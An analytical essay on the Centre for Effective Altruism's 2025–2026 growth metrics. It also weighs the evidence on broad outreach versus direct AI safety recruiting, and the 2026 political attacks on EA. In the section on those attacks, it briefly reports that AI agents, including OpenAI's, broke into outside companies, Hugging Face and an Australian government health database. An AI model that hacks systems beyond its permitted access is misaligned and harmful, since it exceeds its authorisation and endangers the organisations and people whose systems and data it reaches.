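In February 2026 the other three funds were in what Zach and Oscar called maintenance mode while CEA looked for people to lead them. CEA planned to hire full-time chairs for the EA Infrastructure Fund and a new version of the Long-Term Future Fund, but only "possibly" for the Global Health and Development Fund. CEA may be hesitating simply because GiveWell already directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to global health, which could leave a small fund with little to add.

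The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on catastrophic risks, was to get a new name and an updated scope, but Zach and Oscar did not say what that scope would be. Donors could see more easily where their money was likely to go if the name mentioned AI. A broader scope would give the managers more freedom to change their minds.

The merger also brought the stricter meaning of "principles-first" into CEA. Since 2023 the Infrastructure Fund had declined to fund groups devoted to a single cause, while CEA continued to support summits about existential risk. The two policies can coexist if the funds serve different purposes, but CEA now needs to explain why "principles-first" excludes a project in one part of the organisation and allows a similar one in another.

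CEA also uses its conferences to encourage giving. At EA Global and EAGx events in 2025, it worked with Giving What We Can and recorded 151 new pledges to donate 10% of income, as well as 205 trial pledges. If a trial counts as a tenth of a full pledge, the total was 76% higher than in 2024. Donors can choose their own cause, so these pledges are about as close as CEA gets to promoting the principles and letting people draw their own conclusions.

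### What the growth figures measure

CEA aimed to grow by 7.5–10% in 2025 and grew by 20–25%. These figures come from a model of an engagement funnel, in which many people look into EA and fewer go on to committed work. For each level of the funnel, CEA chose actions that usually indicate that much interest.

| Level | What counts, for example | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | Viewing three pages of the website, clicking a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
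| Actively involved | Attending an EAGx event, finishing an online course | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing to impact | Attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Actualizing impact | Holding a high-impact job after recent contact with CEA | 2,250 | 2,700 |

Anyone who qualifies for a higher level also counts at the lower ones, and people aren't counted in years when they do nothing that qualifies. CEA adds estimates for people it can't identify, such as most website visitors. It left out its Community Building Grants, for which it lacked good annual data, and thinks including them would have lowered the growth rate somewhat.

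Growth varied by programme. Attendance at EA Global rose by 28%, to 2,943, after CEA moved its East Coast conference to New York and sent more emails inviting people to apply. This growth is especially convincing because CEA kept the same admission standard. The number of people who finished an online course rose by 37%, to 769. The counts in *CEA is growing again* show EAGx attendance rising from 2,866 to 3,238, which is 13%, although the printed figure is 20%. This discrepancy doesn't change the overall finding of growth.

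Growth at the first level is harder to interpret. The largest increase was in visitors who viewed at least three pages of the website, from 31,000 to about 40,200. CEA redesigned the site that year, and a new layout can change how many pages people open without making them more interested in EA.

Most of the growth in CEA's measure of impact, the number of people "actualizing impact", came from people who had taken part in its programmes and then found a high-impact job. But about 30% came from people who already had such a job when they first had contact with CEA, so an AI researcher could raise the number by going to one conference, without changing anything about their work. CEA also warns that the number mostly reflects its programmes of 2023 and 2024. The last part of the year is an estimate, because CEA lost access to the job data in November.

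Overall, costs grew much less than participation. CEA's spending rose by 0.4%, excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office that it had taken on during the year. The exception was the first level, where costs rose by 24%, or by 59% including marketing and communications.

One reader, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that a 25% rise is less impressive if engagement has often gone up or down by 10–20% in a year, and asked for data covering more years. Applications to EA Global have varied that much. There were 5,988 in 2022, when FTX's money was still plentiful, but the number fell by about a third in 2023 and by another 14% in 2024. Some of the growth in 2025 was therefore recovery, though CEA had set out to end the decline.

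CEA's lower target for 2026 was 10% at each of the four levels in the table and 15% at a new level for people who have only heard of EA.

The model doesn't record, at any level, which cause a person works on or how well they understand the principles. If EA Global gained 500 AI researchers and lost 200 people who work on malaria, the model would show the same growth as if it had gained 500 people who work on malaria and lost 200 AI researchers. Applicants to the conference already tell CEA about their work and plans, so CEA could probably publish attendance by cause without asking new questions. Evidence of how well people understand the principles would be harder to collect, but CEA could start by asking course participants, before the course and a year later, which cause they favour and what would change their mind.

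## Whether broad outreach brings people into AI work that direct recruiting would miss

CEA says that talking about how to do good reaches people whom a campaign for one cause would miss. For AI safety, the claim implies that some people now in the field would not be there if everyone had recruited only for AI. Critics answer that direct recruiting now brings people in faster and is more open about its purpose. Both routes have produced AI safety researchers. The dispute is over how many of them the other route would have missed, which most of the published evidence does not measure.

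### Robinson's own path

For years, a friend tried to interest Robinson in AI safety without mentioning EA. Robinson, a former management consultant then working at a start-up, did not find the arguments compelling and did not understand why his friend cared so much. Then the friend told him that Open Philanthropy was hiring. Robinson had never heard of Open Philanthropy or EA, but he liked the idea of a career spent helping others as much as he could.

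While managing grants for human health and farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, he at first saw AI safety as "a delusion of privileged tech bros". He says he changed his mind after many hours talking with people who shared his values but disagreed about causes. Many of them were vegans who gave 10% of their income to the global poor, so he could not dismiss them as engineers hoping to get rich.

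The story fits CEA's claim well, because Robinson had heard the direct pitch many times without being persuaded. It is weaker evidence for the kind of outreach CEA does. He arrived through a job vacancy that he heard about from the same friend who had been recruiting him for AI. He then worked for a foundation that funded AI safety, during years when AI was improving quickly, so the friend might eventually have succeeded anyway. Robinson also accepts that some people have the opposite experience, losing interest in abstract philosophy but getting excited about a particular cause.

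### How many people change cause

Robinson cited a figure in 2024 that 42% of people in EA had changed cause since joining, which comes from 1,944 answers in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*. He inferred that at least thousands of people had switched. Of those who described their earlier cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. Just over half of the people who had switched chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. Multiplying that share by 42% suggests that about 22% of all respondents had joined EA for some other reason and now put the long-term future first.

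That is a lot of people, but not all of them count as AI recruits. The long-term category also included pandemics and nuclear war. Among people who had started with poverty or animals, AI was the most common new priority, but well under half chose it. Many respondents may have changed their opinion without changing their job, and people who had left EA mostly would not have taken the survey. The survey also predates ChatGPT by three years, and someone outside EA was much less likely to come across the case for worrying about AI in 2019 than in 2026.

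The newer data do not follow individuals, so we can't tell from AI's rising ratings in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* how many members changed their minds. One question is more relevant to Robinson's argument. Respondents, on average, somewhat agreed that they had learned a lot from people in EA with different priorities, but this doesn't show that they took up those people's causes.

### What people in the field credit

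Open Philanthropy has twice asked people what led them into this kind of work. In autumn 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. Staff and advisers invited people whose careers seemed especially promising. Most of the influences respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018.

University groups received 65–75% of the credit that respondents gave to EA groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%. But when respondents could also credit individuals, conversations with specific people got about 30% of the total, while groups and discussion platforms together got about 10%. Peter Singer's writing was among the most influential items, alongside 80,000 Hours, CEA and the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about AI risk. Singer is best known for his arguments about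 poverty and animals, so his influence is some of the better evidence that people reach long-term causes through a general case for doing good.

The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) reports what they listed, unprompted, among the four most important influences on their careers.

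| Influence | Share listing it in their top four |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |
| An online course in AI safety fundamentals | 2% |

These answers are weaker evidence for the general route than they first appear. They mainly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when MATS and the AI safety courses were new and small. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, which funds many of these projects, found some respondents through the projects, and respondents may have named those projects more readily because a funder was asking. The entry for university groups also doesn't separate EA groups from AI safety groups, the distinction that matters most here.

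Sixty percent of respondents named at least one project or organisation that Bergal's team funded. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reasonably uses this result to argue that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruiting. But the 60% includes both people who credited EA Global and people who credited MATS, so it can't be used to choose between the two.

Both surveys also covered only people who had entered the field or were close to it. Rose pointed out that the 2020 survey would miss anyone whom EA had completely put off. For example, if an EA group bores a talented programmer who would have enjoyed an AI safety group, she won't be in the sample.

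Bergal also collected nine career stories, chosen to illustrate the range rather than to represent the field. Five people had come through EA, and three through Harvard student circles concerned with AI safety and existential risk. The last, Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was in his first week at university when someone handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

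Catherine Brewer's story is the most like Robinson's. Brewer joined the EA group at Oxford, argued with friends there about AI, and came to take it seriously. Brewer guesses that having those people around brought this forward by perhaps six months. Adam Kaufman, by contrast, had thought since childhood that superhuman AI would be frightening. He needed colleagues and a sense of urgency more than an introduction to moral philosophy, and he found both in Harvard's AI safety group.

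Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more people doing valuable AI safety work had come through EA, whereas now they more often find AI safety directly. She gives no figures, but her team funds both routes and has little reason to favour either.

CEA's own part is harder to isolate. In a 2022 survey of 80,000 Hours users, 59% credited CEA with some influence on their career plans, but only 7% called it the most influential EA resource, compared with 61% for 80,000 Hours. Users of 80,000 Hours would be expected to rank 80,000 Hours highly. Still, if CEA often adds to an influence that began elsewhere, it has less to build on now that 80,000 Hours puts AI first.

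### What the direct programmes can show

Direct recruiting attracts many applicants. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of its selection process (MATS, 2026). Jacob's *Lateral Workshop applications* reports that a three-day workshop for experienced professionals moving into AI safety drew more than 700 applications for its first session. McCurdy's *Rekindling the Fire*, a presentation to EA organisers, puts public awareness of EA at about 2%, so broad outreach can still reach few people.

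The field has grown along with these programmes. *Building the field of AI safety* counts a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, and an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact puts the number at two to three thousand. Progress in AI explains part of this growth, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

None of these figures shows how people first came to the field. There doesn't seem to be a recent public figure for the share of BlueDot participants or MATS fellows who came through EA. Without one, critics can't use these programmes' success as evidence against CEA, because many of the applicants may have come through EA.

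MATS mostly works with people who are already interested. Its director, Ryan Kidd, says it puts more emphasis on helping them progress faster than on persuading others to join, because researchers take a long time to train and mentors are scarce. The fellows' answers fit this. According to MATS, 37% said that without the winter 2023–24 programme they would have done independent alignment research, with or without a mentor, and 21% said they would have taken a job at a technology company outside alignment. In a later MATS survey of alumni, 78% of those who replied were working on alignment, but fewer than half replied.

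A student might hear arguments about AI risk in an EA group, take a BlueDot course and then go to MATS. All three could truthfully list her as a success, so adding their totals would count her three times.

A better test of direct recruiting is an AI alignment course that BlueDot's founders ran in 2022 while working at EA Cambridge. It admitted 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. By early 2024 the organisers counted 123 who did so roughly full-time, an increase of 105. Of those 105, 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and the organisers judged that most of these 20 would not have been in the field without the course. They thought it had helped the other 85 get there sooner or do better work. At £440 a student, the whole course cost about £7,500 for each of the 20.

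The organisers were assessing their own course, and everyone on it had applied to learn about AI alignment. But unlike the large surveys, they separated the people they had persuaded from those they had only helped with plans they already had.

Direct recruiting itself grew out of broad outreach, as the course's home in Cambridge also shows. Kidd once organised an EA group in Queensland, and McCurdy lists him and BlueDot's Dewi Erwan among former community builders who went on to do impactful work. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* argues that by 2022 EA's groups and conferences had helped to develop the arguments and people that such programmes drew on. EA probably deserves credit for that, but a programme that needed EA to get started may now manage without it, since MATS, for example, does not need a new founder every year.

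Senior people in EA seem to want both broad outreach and direct recruiting. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* covers 25 people who attended that year's forum. They strongly agreed that AI safety should include many people who aren't into EA, that most AI outreach should leave EA ideas out, and that top universities should have separate groups for AI safety and EA. But they leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas. The organisers had chosen many of the attendees for their knowledge of branding and funding, so their opinions about recruitment are informed, but the survey didn't measure recruitment itself.

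### How many would have come anyway

The testimonials can't show how many people would have entered AI safety without EA groups. Suppose that 100 people enter the field through these groups in one year, and all of them sincerely credit their group. The groups added 80 people if 20 would have entered anyway, but only 10 if 90 would have. The testimonials could read much the same in both cases.

Now suppose that the same money spent on direct recruiting would also bring in 100 people, and that 80 of them would have come anyway. (That is close to what the organisers of the 2022 course estimated for their own newcomers.)

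| EA group entrants who would have come anyway | People added by EA groups | People added by direct recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 80 of 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 of 100 | 10 | 20 |

The verdict changes at 80. The number of recruits matters too. In general, EA groups add more people to the field when

B(1 − b) > D(1 − d)

where B and D are the numbers of people whom EA groups and direct programmes bring in for the same money, and b and d are the shares who would have come anyway. If direct recruiting brought in 300 people instead of 100, it would add 60, and EA groups would do better only if fewer than 40 of their 100 would have come anyway.

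Nobody has a good estimate of b. It has probably risen since 2019, because students now hear about AI risk whether or not they meet anyone from EA. But hearing the argument doesn't always persuade people, as Robinson's friend discovered. The share is probably low for people like Robinson, who cared about doing good and had already rejected the case for AI safety, and high for people like Kaufman. So b depends heavily on which kind of person is now joining EA groups. Students still want to join them. Zach and Oscar reported that every EA group at CEA's pilot universities received more applications for its introductory course in autumn 2024 than a year earlier.

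The groups would still have value if b were high. The leaders in Rethink Priorities' survey said, on average, that having one more person of a typical junior hire's calibre join EA was worth about $2 million. By that estimate, 10 extra people would be worth about $20 million. However, many respondents found the question difficult, and a few very high answers can raise an average.

The table also leaves out how much sooner people start. If 90 people would have come anyway but arrive six months sooner, as Brewer guessed, the field gains 45 years of work. The 10 people who would never have come add 200 years if each works for 20 years, but 50 if only the next five years matter. On short timelines, then, bringing people in sooner is worth nearly as much as persuading new ones. This helps the critics' case for direct recruiting, since programmes like MATS specialise in getting people into the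 field faster.

People also disagree about how soon a newcomer becomes useful. One commenter on Bergal's post expected that perhaps half of those who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the research ability of AI systems. Someone replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, which is much faster than the three years or so that MacAskill allowed for a typical member of a student group. If the reply is right, general outreach in 2026 could still help even if AGI comes before 2030.

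### People who leave other causes for AI

When someone moves from global health to AI, AI work gains a person and global health loses one. In the 2019 survey, 55% of people who chose the long-term future as their top broad cause had changed cause, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. Good arguments for AI safety would produce this difference, but so would the selection effects that Besceli described in EA groups.

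How much the loss matters depends on how valuable the causes are relative to each other. If EA groups in the invented example add 50 people to AI safety, and 30 of them would otherwise have campaigned effectively against factory farming, someone who values the two kinds of work equally should count a net gain of 20 people. Someone who thinks a year of AI work does ten times as much good should count a net gain equivalent to 47 people in AI safety. CEA promotes no single cause, so it has more reason than an AI safety organisation to keep track of what other causes lose.

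Direct programmes may draw fewer people away from other causes. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done instead, 41% mentioned working at a technology company. Global health loses no one when an engineer leaves an advertising firm for AI safety. But direct recruiters can draw people away from valuable work. One commenter on Bergal's post had met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch.

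Others replied that the field also needs managers, recruiters and communicators, and one said they knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. The same person said Kairos had tried to word its decision emails to encourage applicants to consider other work if it suited them better. That seems a sensible precaution, though it depends on whether a recruiter for one cause can judge what someone could achieve in another.

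### A study that could settle it

An experiment that randomly assigned applicants to an introductory course on EA or on AI safety, and checked where they worked a few years later, would miss the people CEA has in mind. Those people would ignore an advertisement for an AI course, so they would not apply.

A better design would assign courses to universities at random. CEA and BlueDot could pick, say, 60 universities with no active EA or AI safety group, then advertise an EA course at 20, an AI safety course at another 20, and neither at the rest. Five years later, researchers would count how many people from each set of universities worked on AI safety, poverty and animals, including people who never took a course. If the EA universities produced more AI safety workers than the AI universities for the same money, CEA would have strong evidence for its claim. The universities with no advertised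 course would show how many people enter the field without any recruiting, and the figures for poverty and animals would show what the other causes had gained or lost.

The main difficulty is that few people from any one university go into AI work, and in the 2020 survey four universities accounted for about half of the groups' influence. Sixty universities might be too few to detect a moderate difference, and one gifted organiser could distort the result.

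MATS and BlueDot could ask applicants where they first came across AI safety, what they thought of it then, and what changed their minds. A single MATS programme has drawn more than 2,000 applicants, so the answers would soon show what share of people still come through EA, and how many of those had previously rejected the case for AI safety.

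## What the political attacks of 2026 mean for a shared name

A community with many causes may bring people to AI safety whom a narrower campaign would miss, but its causes also share a reputation. Robinson acknowledged in 2024, after the fraud at FTX, that a scandal in one cause could hurt the others. The trouble in 2026 began with a policy dispute rather than a crime. Officials and advisers around President Trump attacked EA over AI and used its other causes against it.

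### From a contract dispute to a campaign

The first attack came in February, when Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, was demanding access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose and Anthropic would not agree to his terms. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of EA to force the military into submission, and punned on the name with "defective altruism" (reproduced in Peacock, 2026, *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*). News reports in the autumn often quoted these words alongside the September attacks, but Hegseth had written them almost seven months earlier, about one company's contract.

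A July essay from the magazine Compact, reprinted in Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026), criticized EA's moral philosophy, arguing that people naturally love their own daughter more than a stranger far away and that EA treats this as a defect. Robinson's version of impartiality applies only to what people choose to spend on helping others, so the essay attacked a stronger principle than the one CEA promotes.

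The wider campaign began in mid-September, after AI agents had hacked outside companies and the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had called for slower development. Trump responded that fears of AI were a hoax. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said organisations linked to EA were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Within days, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a campaign that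 cast effective altruists as the enemy.

### Why AI regulation was the occasion

The administration wanted to avoid regulating AI. According to Forlini, it feared losing ground to China and feared that slower AI development would bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. But it was hard to present the people calling for a slowdown as a fringe, because they included some of the best-known executives in the industry, and members of both parties in Congress were worried about AI safety.

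EA made an easier target because few Americans had heard of it, about 70% of its members lean left, and some of them hold views on animals or open borders that most voters would find odd. Forlini interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit general anxiety about AI before Congress could pass laws in response to it. This interpretation fits the timing well, since the September posts followed the calls for a slowdown, not anything EA had done.

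A memo that reached reporters the following week accused EA of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and perhaps machine minds over Americans, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). It also listed abortion and veganism, mentioned Bankman-Fried, and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built EA's network.

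A political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote this memo. It circulated in the White House, and the press often calls it a White House memo. Because an outside adviser wrote it, it is better evidence of what Trump's allies expected to persuade him than of official policy.

The memo was meant to discredit warnings about AI, yet only one of its four comparisons is about machines. "Foreigners over citizens" is a complaint about global health, "shrimp over families" is about animal welfare, and the remaining one is about longtermism. Robinson had imagined trouble starting in one cause and spreading to the others. The memo's author instead took the least popular-sounding ideas from every cause and used them against the warnings about AI.

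### Criticism from the left

The left also attacked EA that autumn, for nearly opposite reasons. Trump's allies think effective altruists want to hold Silicon Valley back. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) presents EA as a philosophy that the Valley's elite embraced because it justified their wealth and power. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that EA's beliefs were crazy and dangerous, though this donor had also invested in an AI company.

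Jacobin illustrated its November article with a photograph of Caroline Ellison, who once ran FTX's sister company. Robinson had publicly condemned Manifund's decision to hire her. The caption mentioned an uproar over the hire but still described Manifund as an EA organization. So CEA's public break with Manifund may have reassured members, but the appointment still became a story about EA.

Much of this coverage introduces EA to new readers through AI. In France, Puel (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, described EA as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. Someone who first hears of EA this way will probably continue to think of it as an AI movement, even if they later learn about its work on malaria nets.

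### How CEA answered

CEA does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the attacks. Its fullest public answer is Robinson's interview with AFP, which eNCA carried on 9 November. He acknowledged that AI safety gets the most emphasis but said it would be false to say that EA is AI safety, citing the money that goes to global health.

Robinson saw the attention as an opportunity because people were now curious about EA. He thought some critics had honestly misunderstood it because its ideas are "just strange enough" to be misunderstood, and that EA could better explain how it handles hard tradeoffs. He also said that EA was "on an up", and pointed to attendance at the New York conference in October. Attendance is a reasonable sign of morale among people who already like EA, but it doesn't show what anyone else thinks, and some attendees had presumably made their plans before September.

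Misunderstanding explains only some of the hostility. Whoever wrote the memo seems to have known EA's causes and picked the ones that would sound worst. A clearer account of why shrimp might matter would help a curious reader but would not persuade someone who needs an opponent in a fight over regulation.

CEA had made improving EA's reputation one of the four parts of its 2025 strategy, so the attacks were also an early test of that work, and CEA had little in place. Zach and Oscar reported in February 2026 that the communications team had started the previous year with one full-time employee, aimed for seven and finished with three, after five people joined and three left. CEA cut back a planned network of spokespeople because coordinating them took too much staff time. It gained 15% more followers on social media and ran a series of stories about members. Zach and Oscar wrote that these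 efforts had "not yet translated into impactful outcomes" outside the community.

They saw more progress inside EA, where members seemed happier to be associated with it, though the evidence was mostly anecdotal. One candidate had kept EA off her CV until she read an April Fools' post by a CEA employee that made fun of people who call themselves "EA-adjacent". She then applied for a job at CEA.

Zach and Oscar also expected growth to make EA harder to attack, since critics could no longer say it was dead. The events of September count against that, because Trump's allies attacked EA as a powerful network. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who leads Giving What We Can, told AFP that the movement was now large enough to influence the world and that people were noticing. If he is right, more growth could bring more attacks.

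### Others who defended the broad picture

Hoeijmakers thinks it is good that EA has no leader, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Having no leader helped in the autumn, because no single person's disgrace or clumsy interview could be taken to represent all of EA, as Bankman-Fried's had been. But it also meant that several people defended EA in different ways, and their answers aren't entirely consistent.

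In October, Peter Singer replied to the slogan in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He contrasted the administration's cuts to foreign aid with GiveWell's record of directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. Unlike Robinson in the published interview, Singer also argued that EA had been right about AI. People in the movement had warned a decade earlier that AI might not follow human wishes, and OpenAI's agents had since broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and an Australian government health database. Those incidents support that warning but are much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction, and Singer says he is not a "doomer".

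Singer reports that a cover of The Economist called EA "this century's biggest idea". He says that most people familiar with EA's ideas support them, and links to the magazine's 1 October article about how EA conquered the world as his source. The cover's wording is a judgement about EA's importance, however, and a critic who believes that EA secretly runs AI policy could quote it just as readily.

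Olvera tried to correct the picture of what EA does by listing achievements that included bans on pesticides often used in suicides, the removal of lead from paint, the final trial of a malaria vaccine and early funding for campaigns to build more housing. According to Olvera, most people in AI safety work on concrete problems such as cybersecurity and export controls, and only a loud minority thinks AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone. Olvera suspects that some of that minority privately think the chance is smaller and exaggerate it to get people to act.

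Olvera bases this on conversations, not a survey. It may well be accurate, but it would not have helped much in September. Trump said the whole thing was a hoax, and someone who puts the risk at 5% disagrees with that almost as much as someone who puts it at 95%.

### The case against keeping a distance

Some of these defences are open to the objection that EA would be unconvincing and ungrateful if it stepped back from AI safety now. Nobody seems to have argued this at length in reply to Robinson. In the AFP report, Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference, came closest. He had found EA's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thinks he was totally wrong. He said that without EA's pioneers, nobody would take the issue very seriously today.

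Anthropic's experience supports the first half of the objection. Daniela Amodei has said that she doesn't identify with the term, Dario Amodei has denied being a member, and the philosopher Amanda Askell, an early employee, has said that EA is not a theme at the company. The memo still put the Amodeis at the centre of the movement. They had real connections to it through friends, family and early funders, so their denials were easy to dismiss. Denials from CEA would be even easier to dismiss, given its conference programmes and where its money has come from.

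Fairness is a separate question. People working on AI safety took most of the abuse in September, and many of them came to the work through EA. They have reason to feel used if EA's defenders bring up AI to claim credit for foresight but switch to malaria when AI becomes awkward to discuss.

Robinson's statement mostly avoids this, because he said that AI safety gets the most emphasis before he said that EA is broader than that. Both claims are true, and CEA would mislead people if it dropped either. But in the remarks AFP published, he explained what else EA does and did not defend the warnings about AI. The interview was edited and may leave out a good deal. Even so, Singer's approach seems better here, because he described the whole movement and also defended the unpopular part.

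### What polls show

The best data on public opinion come from two surveys that the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran before any of these attacks. Rethink Priorities asked people whether they had heard of EA, then asked those who said they understood it to explain it in their own words. The first set of results appears in *Pulse 2024*, and the second on the Centre for Effective Altruism's Forum.

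| US adults | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 4,890 | about 5,600 |
| Said they had heard of EA | 12% | 12% |
| Could explain it, on a lenient test | 2% | 1–2% |
| Could explain it, on a strict test | under 1% | about 1% or less |
| Positive, among those who could explain it | 51% (strict), 70% (lenient) | 65–70% |
| Negative, among those who could explain it | 38% (strict), 22% (lenient) | 20–28% |

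The 12% is mostly noise, since 8% of people also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. The apparent improvement on the strict test is also unreliable, because one per cent of 5,600 is 56 people and a few answers can change the result substantially. Low awareness also weakens Singer's contrast between EA's majority support and Trump's poor approval ratings, since nearly every American has an opinion of Trump but perhaps one in a hundred knew enough about EA to have an opinion of it.

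For everyone else, the researchers described EA in a few sentences that named global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. In 2025, 57% liked the idea, 36% were neutral and 7% disliked it, so mentioning AI alongside other causes did not put many people off. However, the researchers did not test a description without AI, and a neutral description is very different from a Defense Department slogan.

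Democrats were more favourable than Republicans, by 67% to 50%. Support had fallen a little since 2024, with one of the largest drops among Republicans. The administration was therefore addressing an audience whose support had begun to fall before Hegseth's post.

The surveys also contain the only measured sign of shared damage. Among people who could explain EA on the strict test, those who knew of FTX rated EA 4.4 on average, while those who didn't rated it 5.6. Knowing about FTX may not be the cause, because people who follow financial news could dislike EA for other reasons. But the gap is large, and Robinson's concession would lead us to expect it.

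### Which causes pay for the name

No published poll seems to have measured opinion of EA since September 2026, so claims about how the attacks affected it are impressions. Forlini does cite a Politico poll about AI, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and thinks hostility to AI grew after the campaign began. The poll suggests that the attacks failed to make the public relaxed about AI, but a single poll can't show a trend, and the hacking incidents would have frightened people anyway.

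The attacks are more likely to hurt AI safety in Washington. A Republican senator might share the public's worry and still hesitate to back a bill that colleagues associate with shrimp and Bankman-Fried, and that hesitation wouldn't show up in a national survey. Forlini reports a fear that the attacks could break up the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules. AI safety would have had enemies without EA, since "doomer" was already an insult, but the shared name let them talk about shrimp when they might otherwise have had to talk about the hacks.

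Rethink Priorities could measure fairly cheaply how the effective altruism label affects people's views. It could describe the same AI bill to two groups and tell only one that effective altruists support it. It could run the same test on two other groups with a malaria charity.

So far, there is little sign that the attacks have hurt global health. Coefficient Giving announced its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in July, before the September campaign, so that decision isn't evidence either way. GiveWell's donations for late 2026 will be a better guide. The complaint about foreigners would apply to malaria nets even if EA had never worked on AI. Singer notes that the same administration had already cut foreign aid, which did far more direct harm to global health than a memo could.

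Animal welfare may have suffered most from the shared name. Its advocates had no part in the dispute over AI regulation, but "shrimp over families" became the phrase that reporters repeated. In 2025 CEA had advised the Shrimp Welfare Project on an appearance on The Daily Show, an American comedy programme, where the charity could explain its work. It had no such chance in the memo, though the attention has presumably led some people to look up shrimp welfare for the first time.
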